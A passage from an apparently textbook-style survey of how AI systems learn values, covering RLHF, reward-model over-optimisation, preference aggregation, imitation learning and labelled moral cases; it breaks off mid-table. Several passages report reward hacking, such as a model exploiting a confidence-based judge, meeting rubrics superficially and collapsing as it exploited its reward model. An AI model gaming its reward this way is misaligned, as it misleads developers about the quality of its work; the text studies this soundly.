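$$-E\Big[\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))}}\Big]$$

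where *y*_w is the reply the person preferred and *y*_l is the one they rejected. The network can then score replies that nobody has seen, although it may score them badly if they are unlike the ones people compared.

For this reason, developers usually penalise the machine for drifting away from the model it started as. The policy π maximises

$$E\Big[r(x,y)-\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\Big]$$

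where π₀ is the starting model and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows as the new one favours replies that the old one rarely gave. Suppose the starting model gives only replies A and B, equally often, and their scores differ by ln 4. With λ at 1, the best policy gives A four times as often as B. With λ at 0.5 it gives A sixteen times as often, and without a penalty it always gives A.

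### Backflips and instructions

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to teach machines tasks that people can recognise but can't demonstrate, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip. They describe their method as a special case of an assistance game, in which the person can only state preferences. People watched pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds and chose the better one, usually within five seconds. A clip's score was the sum of the rewards for its steps. The method also allowed for a 10% chance that a person had answered at random, since people sometimes make mistakes even when the choice is obvious.

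The robot learned the backflip from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. The researchers also tried eight simulated robotics tasks with a known reward, which they hid from the machine. With 700 comparisons per task, it did nearly as well as a machine trained on the reward itself. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the machine matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some games, but it never got past the first level of Q*bert.

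People had to keep making comparisons throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues collected them only at the start, the reward model captured just part of each task. In the tennis-like game Pong, some machines learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same rally endlessly.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. They first used supervised fine-tuning to train GPT-3 to reproduce example responses to about 13,000 prompts. About 40 hired contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's responses to each of about 33,000 other prompts. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, so ranking was a quick way to collect comparisons. Finally, they trained the model on 31,000 prompts, using scores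 from the reward model.

The contractors preferred InstructGPT's responses to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good responses. They preferred even a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They also rated the finished model above one that had only the supervised fine-tuning, so training on comparisons improved the model beyond what it had learned from copying good responses.

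### Written principles and AI judges

Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, and they leave the labellers' reasons unstated. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, replaced many of these comparisons with the judgements of a language model that applies written principles. In the first stage, a model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer using a principle, and rewrites it. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the model writes two answers to each request, and a language model chooses the one that better fits a principle. These choices and human comparisons about helpfulness train a reward model.

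On questions of harm, people therefore mainly contribute a short list of principles, which anyone can read and dispute. But the reward model learns the judge's interpretation of those principles, including any errors the judge makes consistently.

By 2026, developers were combining several sources of reward. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the training of Beam, a large language model with public weights, and gives an unusually open account of what went wrong.

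| Source of the reward | Example | Problem, and Reflection AI's response |
|---|---|---|
| A program that checks the output | Whether a reply follows an instruction about length or format | Training on the check alone led the model to sidestep the user's actual request, so a judge also had to approve the reply |
| A judge with the correct answer | 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining to answer, 0 for a wrong one | An earlier scheme also rewarded confidence, which the judge inferred from wording, and the model learned to exploit this |
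| A judge with a written rubric | Weighted criteria for a spreadsheet or business report | A model could meet the criteria superficially, so a second judge looked for shortcuts and cut the reward to zero |
| A reward model calibrated to human ratings | Whether a reply beats a fixed reference reply on nine attributes, such as clarity and tone | The reward model favoured long replies, so the developers subtracted a penalty for length |

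The scores in the second row are a way to teach a model caution without anyone having to compare a confident answer with a hesitant one. If the model is less than 50% sure of an answer, its expected score for giving it is below 0.5, so it does better to decline.

People still had an important part in training Beam. Every two weeks, annotators rated the latest version's responses to 200–300 prompts, and the developers used the ratings to recalibrate the automated judges. When early versions gave thin answers, how fully a response covered the question counted most towards annotators' overall ratings. As the answers improved, staying focused became more important. A reward model fitted only to the early ratings would have kept rewarding coverage.

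Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, used written criteria to reward traits such as honesty and openness to correction. A language model generated conversations that tested 15 traits in 12 domains, including law and health, and each conversation had its own criteria for a good response. These conversations made up only 5% of the reinforcement learning data. Compared with a model trained on the usual data with the same amount of computing, the new model did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations of safety and benefit. Thirty of these gains and three of the declines were statistically significant. The researchers work at OpenAI and some of the tests were internal, so independent replication would be useful.

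Such criteria make the target more explicit than a bare comparison does. They also bring RLHF closer to learning from examples of right behaviour, because many of them describe how a good assistant responds and include little about the response's consequences.

### Approval and value

A reward model is trained on which of two outputs certain people chose, given what they could see. That is narrower than human values, which reward models are often said to represent. For example, Christiano and colleagues removed the usual penalty for large joint forces from their robotics tasks because people watching a video can't see those forces. Excessive force might wear out a real robot's motors, but comparisons of video clips would never teach the robot to avoid it.

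Language models raise the same problem, because the effects of a reply usually come after the rating. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked their contractors to flag "potentially harmful" responses, but stopped because this required too much speculation about how people would use the responses. The contractors instead rated more visible features, such as whether a response contained violent content. They also had to guess what each customer wanted, because the customers had written the prompts.

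In Soares's terms, the contractors were labelling acts rather than outcomes. Training on their labels rewards advice that a contractor likes on reading it, which is usually also advice that leaves the customer better off. But a contractor may prefer advice that doesn't help the customer when an answer is wrong in a way the contractor can't detect, or when the truth is unwelcome.

The instructions to raters also affect what the score means. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had contractors put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because the researchers cared most about those. If the same contractors had followed the evaluation instructions when labelling the training data, the same formula would have produced a different score.

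Developers can make raters' approval better evidence of value by giving raters more time, access to sources, or tests that reveal hidden errors, but the reward model still learns to predict that approval.

### Optimising the score too hard

Even if approval were exactly what developers wanted, a reward model would only approximate it. As training pushes the score up, the model being trained increasingly produces outputs that the reward model scores too highly. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

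Measuring it with people would take an enormous number of ratings. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. The large model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, most of which were used to train smaller reward models. The researchers then optimised a language model's responses for a smaller model's score and measured how the large model's score changed.

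The true score rose at first and then fell, while the small model's score went on rising. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. One way to optimise is *best-of-n* sampling, in which the model writes *n* responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Gao and colleagues found that the gain in the true score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

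with the second formula applying to reinforcement learning. The constants α and β depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, best-of-*n* sampling raises the true score by 1.25 when *d* is 2.5. By the time *d* reaches 5, the formula puts the true score back where it started. Gao and colleagues worked out this formula from tests with up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

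Random errors in the reward model wouldn't necessarily cause this fall. If the errors were independent of the true score and both were normally distributed, raising the reward model's score would still raise the true score, but by less. So either the errors had some other distribution or optimisation was exploiting particular weaknesses in the reward model.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The penalty for drifting from the starting point had the same effect as stopping the training early, and it did not improve the true score that the model reached at a given distance. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula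 also fits methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model.

A more recent study asks how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, start from a simplified model in which the true scores of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With *M* comparisons and a KL divergence of at most *K*, the gain in the true score can't exceed

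$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where *p* is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* responses. In this model the data contain no information about any other response, so the best a machine can do is pick the best relevant one among those 2*M*, and the expected maximum of many normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

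They tested this with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (*M*), using a 70-billion-parameter reward model to supply the true scores. The highest true score that optimisation reached closely followed the square root of log *M*, which rises by only about 40% as the number of comparisons grows 500-fold. For the smallest reward models, a plain logarithm fitted about as well, so the curve's exact shape is less certain than its flatness. Developers can therefore let a model drift further when they have more comparisons, but only a little further with each doubling.

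Both experiments used a network in place of people, and human approval may be easier or harder to approximate. But the same pattern has appeared in practice. Reflection AI's first recipe for improving Beam's conversation reached its best results early, then collapsed as the model exploited its reward model. With their final recipe, which had a stronger reward model and fixes for the exploits they had found, the model kept improving throughout training. As a check, human raters preferred Beam to a rival model 56.3% of the time, close to the 56.5% the automated judge had predicted.

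### Pooling people who disagree

In the earlier example, reply A beat reply B in 80 of 100 comparisons. Every rater may have slightly preferred A and sometimes chosen B by mistake, or 80 raters may have firmly preferred A and 20 firmly preferred B. The formula gives a gap of ln 4 in both cases because it treats disagreement between people as if it were one person's uncertainty.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study this in *Distributional Preference Learning* as *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. Their example is a chatbot that advises students applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and prefer other information to details of the Pell Grant, a form of US aid for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less often, which benefits most users slightly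 but is a serious loss to the students who need the money.

Suppose 80% of the users are richer students and the rest are poorer. Essay tips are worth 1 point to everyone, while information about the grant is worth 10 points to poorer students and nothing to richer ones. On average, the grant information is worth 2 points per user and the tips 1. But each comparison records which option a student preferred, not by how much. The tips win 80% of comparisons, so the reward model scores them higher by ln 4.

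Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if people compare all pairs equally often and there is enough data, the learned scores rank the options by their *Borda count*, a rule also used in elections. Here, an option's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the other options. With more than two options, this ranking can differ from majority rule.

In an example with information about student loans as a third option, richer students prefer essay tips to grants and grants to loans. Poorer students prefer grants to loans and loans to essay tips.

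| Option | Average share of wins if 80% of users are richer | If 60% are richer | If 60% are richer and they misreport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay tips | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| Grants | 60% | 70% | 40% |
| Loans | 10% | 20% | 50% |

When 60% of the users are richer, grants come first because they beat loans every time, even though most users prefer essay tips to grants. If the developers had never asked about loans, essay tips would have come first. So a reward model's ranking of two replies can depend on which other replies were in the data.

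Another problem is that raters can change the result by misreporting their preferences. In the last column, if the richer students pretend to prefer loans to grants, grants fall to last place and the essay tips win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters who understand how the system works have an incentive to do this.

Their own method, distributional preference learning, estimates a range of possible scores for each reply instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that something hidden is affecting people's choices. They tried it on a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. The method detected the conflict without any information about which raters had which instructions. Many attacks on chatbots exploit this conflict by making a harmful answer look helpful, and a system that penalised replies with uncertain scores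 was much less likely to prefer the harmful answers. But detecting a disagreement doesn't settle it, and somebody still has to decide how much the grant matters to the students who need it.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT follows the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than broader "human values". Their contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. When the researchers trained reward models on comparisons from four-fifths of the contractors, the models predicted the choices of the remaining fifth with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for contractors in the training data. The reward models had therefore learned more than the habits of particular individuals. But the same firms supplied all the contractors, so this is only weak evidence that the models would predict the preferences of people in general.

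### Whether preferences are the right target

All these problems concern how well a score captures preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences are the wrong target because they leave out much of the content of people's values, such as whether someone chose a reply for its kindness or its honesty. Some values may also be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can measure them. If so, a single score misrepresents them however much data it is based on.

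Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, requires a person's preferences to be consistent enough to fit a single utility function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also deny that rational agents have to meet this requirement. They add that the theory doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable in the first place, so a perfectly consistent sadist would meet its conditions.

"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles rather than people's preferences, and that everyone affected should help negotiate those standards. For example, many pupils would prefer a tutor who does their homework for them, and that tutor might easily win a series of comparisons. Parents, teachers and the pupils themselves could still agree that a tutor's job is to help pupils do it on their own.

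A defender of RLHF can reply that developers can use comparisons to collect any judgement they like. They can ask people which reply better meets the standards for a tutor, instead of which one they prefer, and the Bradley–Terry formula works just as well. Constitutional AI and the criteria for Beam already do something similar. This answers the objection to comparisons as a technique, but it concedes much of the argument, because the standard now determines what counts as a better reply.

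A defender can point out that even if values are incommensurable, a machine has to give some reply, and any choice between kindness and honesty trades one against the other in practice. A score at least lets developers inspect the trade-off and change it. There is some evidence that a single score is adequate for ordinary conversation. Reflection AI found that one underlying factor accounted for most of the variation in the ratings of Beam's attributes, and that it correlated at 0.95 with overall preference. However, five people rated each pair of replies, and the developers kept only the average of the three who agreed most, which removes some of the disagreement that a critic would want to study. Christiano and colleagues let people answer that they couldn't compare two clips but left those answers out of the data, so a reward model trained this way doesn't reflect the cases in which people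 found no common scale.

The hardest reply for the critics to answer is that people who disagree about what they want from a chatbot will often disagree about its proper role too, so negotiation still needs some procedure to combine their views. Any voting rule has its own oddities and gives people incentives to misreport their views. Negotiation still has an advantage over pooled comparisons because people can give reasons and change their minds. A poorer student could explain to the others why the grant information matters, and they might agree that a college adviser should always mention it, even though most of them would never choose to read it.

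## Copying right behaviour

If the students do agree that a college adviser should always mention the grant, developers can teach this without a score. They write a few hundred conversations in which an adviser mentions it, and train a model to respond the same way. This is imitation learning, which produces a policy from examples of situations and the actions taken in them. The method doesn't represent a goal, so the same conversations would produce the same model even if the grant were worthless.

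### Fitting a policy to the record

Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, treats each recorded moment as a question whose right answer is whatever the demonstrator did. Given *n* demonstrations of *T* steps each, training looks for the policy that makes the recorded actions as probable as possible:

$$\hat\pi=\arg\min_{\pi}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{1}{\pi(a^{i}_{t}\mid s^{i}_{t})}$$

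Here *s* is the situation and *a* is the action the demonstrator took in it. For the walker who goes round the flower bed nine times and crosses it once, the sum is 6.9 for a policy that chooses by coin toss. It is 3.3, the lowest possible value, for a policy that goes round with probability 0.9. For a policy that always goes round, the sum is infinite, because that policy gives the one crossing zero probability.

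Builders can instead count how often the policy's action differs from the recorded one. By that measure, the best policy is to always go round, which differs from the record one time in ten. The choice of measure therefore determines whether the robot copies the crossing, but neither measure indicates whether the crossing was a mistake.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) points out that the logarithmic version is also the basis of language modelling. In supervised fine-tuning, the situation is the prompt plus the response so far, and the action is the next token, a word or part of a word. Each approved response is therefore a demonstration with one step per token. During training the model always continues from approved text, but in use it has to continue from text it has generated itself.

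### One slip leads to another

Unlike an image classifier's mistakes, a policy's mistakes change what it faces next. Dean Pomerleau encountered this problem in 1988 with ALVINN, a neural network that learned to steer a van from recordings of human driving. Human drivers rarely stray far from the road, so the recordings contained almost no examples of how to get back onto it.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much damage this can do. Suppose the copier picks the wrong action with probability ε in the situations the demonstrator meets, and each step of a task costs between 0 and 1. Over *T* steps,

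$$\text{extra cost compared with the demonstrator}\;\le\;T^{2}\varepsilon$$

Suppose a robot follows a narrow path for 100 steps, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a wrong step each time. If it always corrects a wrong step immediately, it averages 0.1 bad steps per trip. If it can never find the path again, every step after the first mistake is also bad, and the average rises to 4.9. On a path of 200 steps, that average is 18.8, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of bad steps. The bound allows for 10 bad steps on the shorter path and 40 on the longer one, and for some tasks the number does grow with the square of the length.

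More recordings of good walking don't necessarily help a learner that has strayed from the path, because they only show walking on it. Fine-tuning a language model on approved responses could have the same problem. If none of those responses starts badly and then recovers, a model that has started badly has no example to follow.

### Asking what to do in the ditch

The usual remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation), which collects advice about the situations the copier itself gets into. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced it in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*.

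1. Record the demonstrator and train a policy on the recordings.
2. Run that policy and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the demonstrator what they would have done in each of them.
4. Add the answers to the data, train a new policy on everything collected so far, and return to step 2.

After enough rounds, one of the policies has an extra cost of at most *uT*ε, plus a constant. The error rate ε is now measured in the situations the policies reach, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. On the 100-step path, if the demonstrator can always get back at a cost of 3 steps, the extra cost is at most 0.3 plus the constant.

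When a mistake is irreversible, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the guarantee is no better than before. Many moral mistakes are irreversible. For example, a demonstrator can show a robot how to get out of a flower bed, but can't show it how to repair the tulips it has trampled.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space, using a person's steering as the example to copy. With plain behaviour cloning, the kart kept falling off, and more laps of data didn't help because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, it stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so no recording showed how to get away from one. Under the cloned policy, Mario often got stuck against an obstacle. Under DAgger's policies, he got stuck in the same places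 during training, but the planner then supplied advice, and the policies learned to jump free.

The third test of DAgger was closer to language. A program read handwritten words one letter at a time, using its guess at the previous letter to help with the next. It got 83.6% of letters right when training always supplied the correct previous letter, and 85.5% when trained with DAgger. The gain was small, probably because a wrong guess affected only a small part of what the program saw next.

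DAgger needs continual access to a demonstrator, which *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) notes many projects can't provide. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) adds that switching constantly between the policy's actions and the expert's makes the system oscillate, so experts struggle to give useful corrections. A variant called HG-DAgger lets the expert decide when to take over, usually once the machine has got into an unsafe state, and hand back control when it is safe again. With moral conduct, the machine has to start doing something wrong before anyone can correct it, and simulation avoids the harm only for wrongs that somebody can simulate.

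### When long tasks do less damage

For years researchers took the *T*² penalty as a basic weakness of behaviour cloning. Foster and colleagues found that under certain conditions it disappears.

An error rate of one step in 1,000 can arise in different ways. The robot might make one slip in every tenth 100-step walk, or it might get one walk in 1,000 wrong from start to finish. If no slip can be undone, the first pattern costs about 5 steps per walk on average and the second costs 0.1. Ross and Bagnell's bound has to allow for the first pattern. Foster and colleagues looked instead at the share of walks in which the copier departs from the demonstrator at all. Until the first departure, both are in the same situations, so this share is the same whether one measures it on the demonstrator's walks or on the copier's. Recordings of good behaviour alone are therefore enough to estimate it, and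 training with the logarithmic objective keeps it small. For a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation, the result is

$$\text{shortfall in total reward}\;\le\;8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. *R* is the largest total reward a task can earn (the smallest is 0), and |Π| is the number of policies the copier could learn. Suppose there are a million candidates and δ is 0.05. Then 1,400 demonstrations guarantee a shortfall of no more than a tenth of *R*, whether the task has 10 steps or 10,000. The older analysis of behaviour cloning gives a bound that also grows with the number of steps.

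The result has conditions:

- The demonstrator's policy has to be among the candidates. If even the best candidate makes mistakes at some fixed rate per step, the penalty for long tasks can return.
- The copier has to use the same parameters at every step, as language models do. If it learns a separate rule for each step, the number of candidates grows with the length of the task.
- The demonstrator has to be consistent. With one who varies, like the walker, cutting the shortfall to a tenth can take 100 times as many demonstrations instead of ten times.

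Foster and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, and longer tasks did not make the copies noticeably worse. Longer tasks did make them worse at a simple language task, closing brackets in the right order, probably because longer strings needed a more complicated demonstrator. All the demonstrators were neural networks, and each copier had the same architecture as its demonstrator, so the first condition held by design, which nobody can arrange for a human demonstrator. The result is encouraging for tasks where a large model can come very close to matching people, but it doesn't make DAgger redundant. Foster and colleagues expect that asking the demonstrator will still help in practice, depending on the problem.

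The result also requires actions that the copier can match exactly. A copier can choose the same word as the demonstrator, but not exactly the same steering angle. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proved that with continuous actions the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a system that naturally damps disturbances. An error that grows by 10% a step is nearly 14,000 times as large after 100 steps. In one of the paper's simulations, a controller that did nothing eventually outperformed every learned policy.

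The paper's proof covers smooth, deterministic copiers. It also applies to inverse reinforcement learning, unless the learner can try things out in the environment. Committing to several actions at a time helped in the paper's simulations, and sufficiently varied demonstrations also help in theory. Compounding errors are therefore a greater risk for a household robot that copies movements than for a chatbot that copies text.

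### Braking because the brake light is on

A copier can also match the demonstrations almost perfectly for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. The first receives images of the road and the dashboard, while the second receives only the road. The dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Braking usually lasts for a while, so the light predicts braking very well in the recordings, and the first network learns to brake when the light is on. When it drives on its own, it never starts braking, because the light comes on only after it has braked. The second network drives better despite having less information, because it has to use the pedestrians in the image to decide when to brake.

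A care robot could make the same mistake. Nurses put on gloves to help a patient, so the gloves are already on in nearly every recorded moment of helping. A robot that uses gloves as its cue to help would never start helping, although it would continue once it had started.

De Haan and colleagues tested the effect by adding the demonstrator's previous action to the copier's input in several simulated control tasks and Atari games. Copiers with this extra information needed many more demonstrations to do as well as those without it, or never did. In Pong, the copier with the extra information was better at predicting recorded moves it had not trained on, but it played worse. They also cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which a network that could see the car's recent path predicted human driving better than one that could not. When driving in simulation, it covered little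 more than half the distance the other network did and needed over twice as many interventions.

These results undermine the obvious way to check a system that copies behaviour, which is to hold back some demonstrations and test how well it predicts them. The light still comes on when the driver brakes in those demonstrations, so a system that relies on the light can still predict them well.

De Haan and colleagues propose training one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, then finding out which subset contains the real causes. One way is to ask the demonstrator what to do in situations where the network's choices differ most between subsets, which took far fewer questions than DAgger. The other is to let the network act using different subsets and keep the one that earns the most reward. The second way doesn't require questioning the demonstrator, but it does require a way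 to measure reward, and people often turn to copying because they don't have one.

Sometimes the cause of an action is missing from the record. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats a hazard on the road as a hidden common cause, which makes the driver brake and thereby turns on the brake light. If the camera never shows the hazard, no choice among the recorded inputs will reveal why the driver braked. People's reasons for acting well are often hidden in the same way. A colleague may keep quiet at a meeting because of something she was told in confidence, and a recording of the meeting would not show that reason.

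### Moral exemplars

The demonstrators discussed so far only had to be good at a task, but some machine ethicists want machines to copy people who are morally good. They draw on virtue ethics, a tradition going back to Aristotle, in which character comes before rules or consequences and people become virtuous partly by following admirable examples. *The Virtuous Machine* (Berberich and Diepold, 2018) proposes that machines should learn by imitating such moral exemplars. *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines* (2018) likewise identifies learning from exemplars as a part of virtue ethics that looks ready to be mechanised.

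The idea suits modern machine learning. *Artificial virtuous agents in a multiagent tragedy of the commons* (Stenseke, 2022) surveys artificial virtue ethics and lists learning from exemplars as one of five prominent themes. Another is the link between virtue ethics and neural networks, which attracts many writers because networks, like virtuous people, can pick up what a situation calls for without general rules.

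Working systems are much rarer than proposals. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, reviewed studies that used reinforcement learning to produce ethical behaviour. They assigned only four to virtue ethics and 12 to duty-based ethics, and thought virtue ethics was less common because virtue is harder to put into code. They also found that teams seldom shared test settings and usually compared their systems with ones that had no ethics. There is therefore little evidence on whether exemplars teach a machine better than rules or rewards do.

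Compounding errors may be a particular problem when a machine learns from moral exemplars. Someone who rarely breaks a promise rarely has to make amends for it, so a record of their conduct will show little about apologising or repairing harm. The machine will do wrong sooner or later, and it will then have few examples of what to do next. Its builders could ask the exemplar what they would do in the machine's place, as in DAgger. They could also record people who are less admirable but have had more practice at putting things right.

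A virtue ethicist may object that copying conduct isn't enough for virtue, because a generous act done for show is not generous. That matters if the aim is a virtuous machine. If the aim is only a machine that behaves well, the objection matters to the extent that reasons affect behaviour, as they do in the brake light example. The driver brakes for pedestrians, while the network brakes when the light is on. They behave alike only while the driver is at the wheel, because the driver's braking turns on the light.

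### Turning examples into a reward

Ordinary people produce far more data than exemplars do. Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, assume that most human behaviour is ethical whatever the person is trying to achieve. Their agent learns its task from an ordinary reward, and a record of what people do in each situation adjusts that reward:

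$$H(s,a)=\begin{cases}-c_n D & \text{if people almost never do } a \text{ and the agent is likelier to}\\ +c_p D & \text{if people nearly always do } a \text{ and the agent is less likely to}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

*D* is the KL divergence between the agent's policy and the people's, and the two constants set the strength of the penalty and the bonus.

In one test, a robot crosses a 10-by-10 grid to fetch milk, with 16 babies in the way, five of them crying. The robot hurts a quiet baby by crossing its square and comforts a crying one by stopping by, but the task reward depends only on the milk and the number of steps. Wu and Lin simulated people who wandered at random, except that 95% of the time they avoided quiet babies and comforted crying ones next to them. A faithful copy of these people would wander too, and might never reach the milk. The robot with the adjusted reward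 learned to fetch it, crossed fewer quiet babies than before the adjustment, and comforted more crying babies than the simulated people had. It now earned reward for comforting crying babies, so it learned routes that passed more of them.

This is a mixed case. The method learns from examples of right behaviour without inferring why people comfort babies, but it produces a score that a learner can pursue beyond the recorded examples. The test gives little evidence about whether most people behave ethically, because Wu and Lin programmed the simulated people to behave ethically. The method also penalises whatever people almost never do, which would include harmless novelties and some unusually good deeds.

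Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison had tried something similar with stories in 2016. Stories about everyday events contain a lot of conduct that nobody bothers to state as a rule. In their example, a robot has to collect a prescription from a pharmacy, and if it is rewarded only for speed, it may earn the most by taking the medicine without paying. Riedl and Harrison's system collects many short stories about such an errand and works out which events usually occur and in what order, such as queueing before being served and paying before leaving. It then rewards the robot for doing something that could happen next in such a story.

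Here too, examples of behaviour become a reward without anyone inferring what customers value. The reward depends on which events have already happened, so it can represent a norm such as paying before leaving. Riedl and Harrison presented this as preliminary work in a small simulated world. They hypothesised that a machine able to understand stories in general could learn the values of the culture that produced them, but they did not test this.

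### What a demonstration can show

Copying has an advantage over inferring values because it needs no model of human rationality. A value learner with the wrong model of the procrastinating gardener might cancel the bulb order. An accurate copier would plant the bulbs on the last possible day, as the gardener did. That is later than the gardener would like, but the tulips would still grow. An accurate copy has only the faults the demonstrator already had, which is one reason some researchers think imitators may be safer than planners.

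People can also demonstrate behaviour they can't score, and this is at least as true of manners as of driving. An experienced nurse knows when to stop explaining and sit quietly with a patient, and can demonstrate this on camera without deciding how much weight to give honesty relative to kindness.

Arnold and colleagues' robot in the corridor is a harder test, because its right move depends on where it came from. A copier that sees only the corridor can't follow this norm, just as a standard reward function can't express it. But if builders let the copier see the last few steps, it can easily learn the right move from examples. Language models routinely use this kind of history, since they read the whole conversation before responding.

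But recent history also misled the networks in Wang's driving experiment. Including it allows a copier to learn a norm about the past, but also gives the copier more chances to learn a by-product of the demonstrator's behaviour instead. To find out which it has learned, builders need situations in which the norm and the by-product would lead to different actions, and ordinary demonstrations may not contain any.

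## Learning moral verdicts from labelled cases

Demonstrations show only what people do, but people can also judge acts they don't perform. A nurse who would never leave a patient on the floor to answer the phone can still say that doing so is wrong, but that it would be all right if the ambulance crew were ringing for directions. A labelled moral case records such a judgement by pairing a description of an act or situation with a verdict. Given enough labelled cases, a machine can learn to produce verdicts on new ones, including cases nobody would want to act out.

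### From one case to the next

People reasoned this way long before computers. In casuistry, a branch of applied ethics, they settle a new dilemma by finding parallels with earlier ones which they already agree on, instead of starting from principles. Anderson and Anderson (2014) observed in *GenEth* that most of the machine ethics systems other researchers had built relied on casuistry to some degree. One, by Bruce McLaren, retrieved earlier cases and principles relevant to a new problem in engineering ethics but didn't give a verdict.

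In 2006, the philosopher Marcello Guarini trained a neural network to classify acts of killing and of allowing someone to die as acceptable or unacceptable, depending on their motives and consequences. *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (Guarini, 2013) describes a later network of the same kind. Each case involves two people, Jack and Jill, and nearly all include a motive or a consequence. For example, "Jill kills Jack to make money" is impermissible, while killing in self-defence and to defend innocent people, with many lives saved as a result, is permissible. The network processes each case one phrase at a time, building an internal description of 24 numbers from which it computes the verdict.

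Guarini used the network to study the philosopher Judith Thomson's 1971 argument about abortion. Thomson imagined that music lovers kidnap you and connect you to a violinist, who will die if you disconnect yourself. She argued that if you may disconnect yourself, then a woman may end a pregnancy that resulted from rape. The argument persuaded some people who had opposed abortion in such cases.

The network learned the verdict these people started with, that you may let someone die, but not kill them, to escape an imposed burden. Guarini then examined a case in which Jill kills Jack to escape an imposed burden, and so avoids nine months in bed and an invasion of her privacy. The network classified this as impermissible, as it had been trained to. But the 24 numbers it used to represent the case were closer to those for permissible cases than to those for impermissible ones, because many permissible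 cases had the same motive or results. Guarini suggests that people who change their minds may similarly sense a likeness between cases before their verdicts reflect it.

Neural networks trained on labelled cases bear on a dispute about whether moral judgement needs principles. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy, who rejects all general moral standards, had suggested that neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without them. Guarini questioned this in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010). Guarini's later network seems to have learned something close to standards, since killing counted against an act and escaping a burden counted in its favour. But it took a separate analysis to discover this, and the network can't output these considerations as reasons.

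### A principle from expert verdicts

GenEth, the program in Anderson and Anderson's paper of that name, produces reasons people can read. Ethicists enter their verdicts on particular cases, and the program derives a principle that accounts for all of them.

The ethicists score each action on each duty, using a positive number for how far it satisfies the duty or a negative number for how far it violates it. Suppose a robot reminds a patient to take some medicine and the patient refuses. The robot can tell the doctor or accept the refusal. In each pair of numbers below, the first is for preventing harm to the patient and the second is for respecting the patient's autonomy.

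| Medicine refused | Tell the doctor | Accept the refusal | Ethicists' verdict | Preferred action minus the other |
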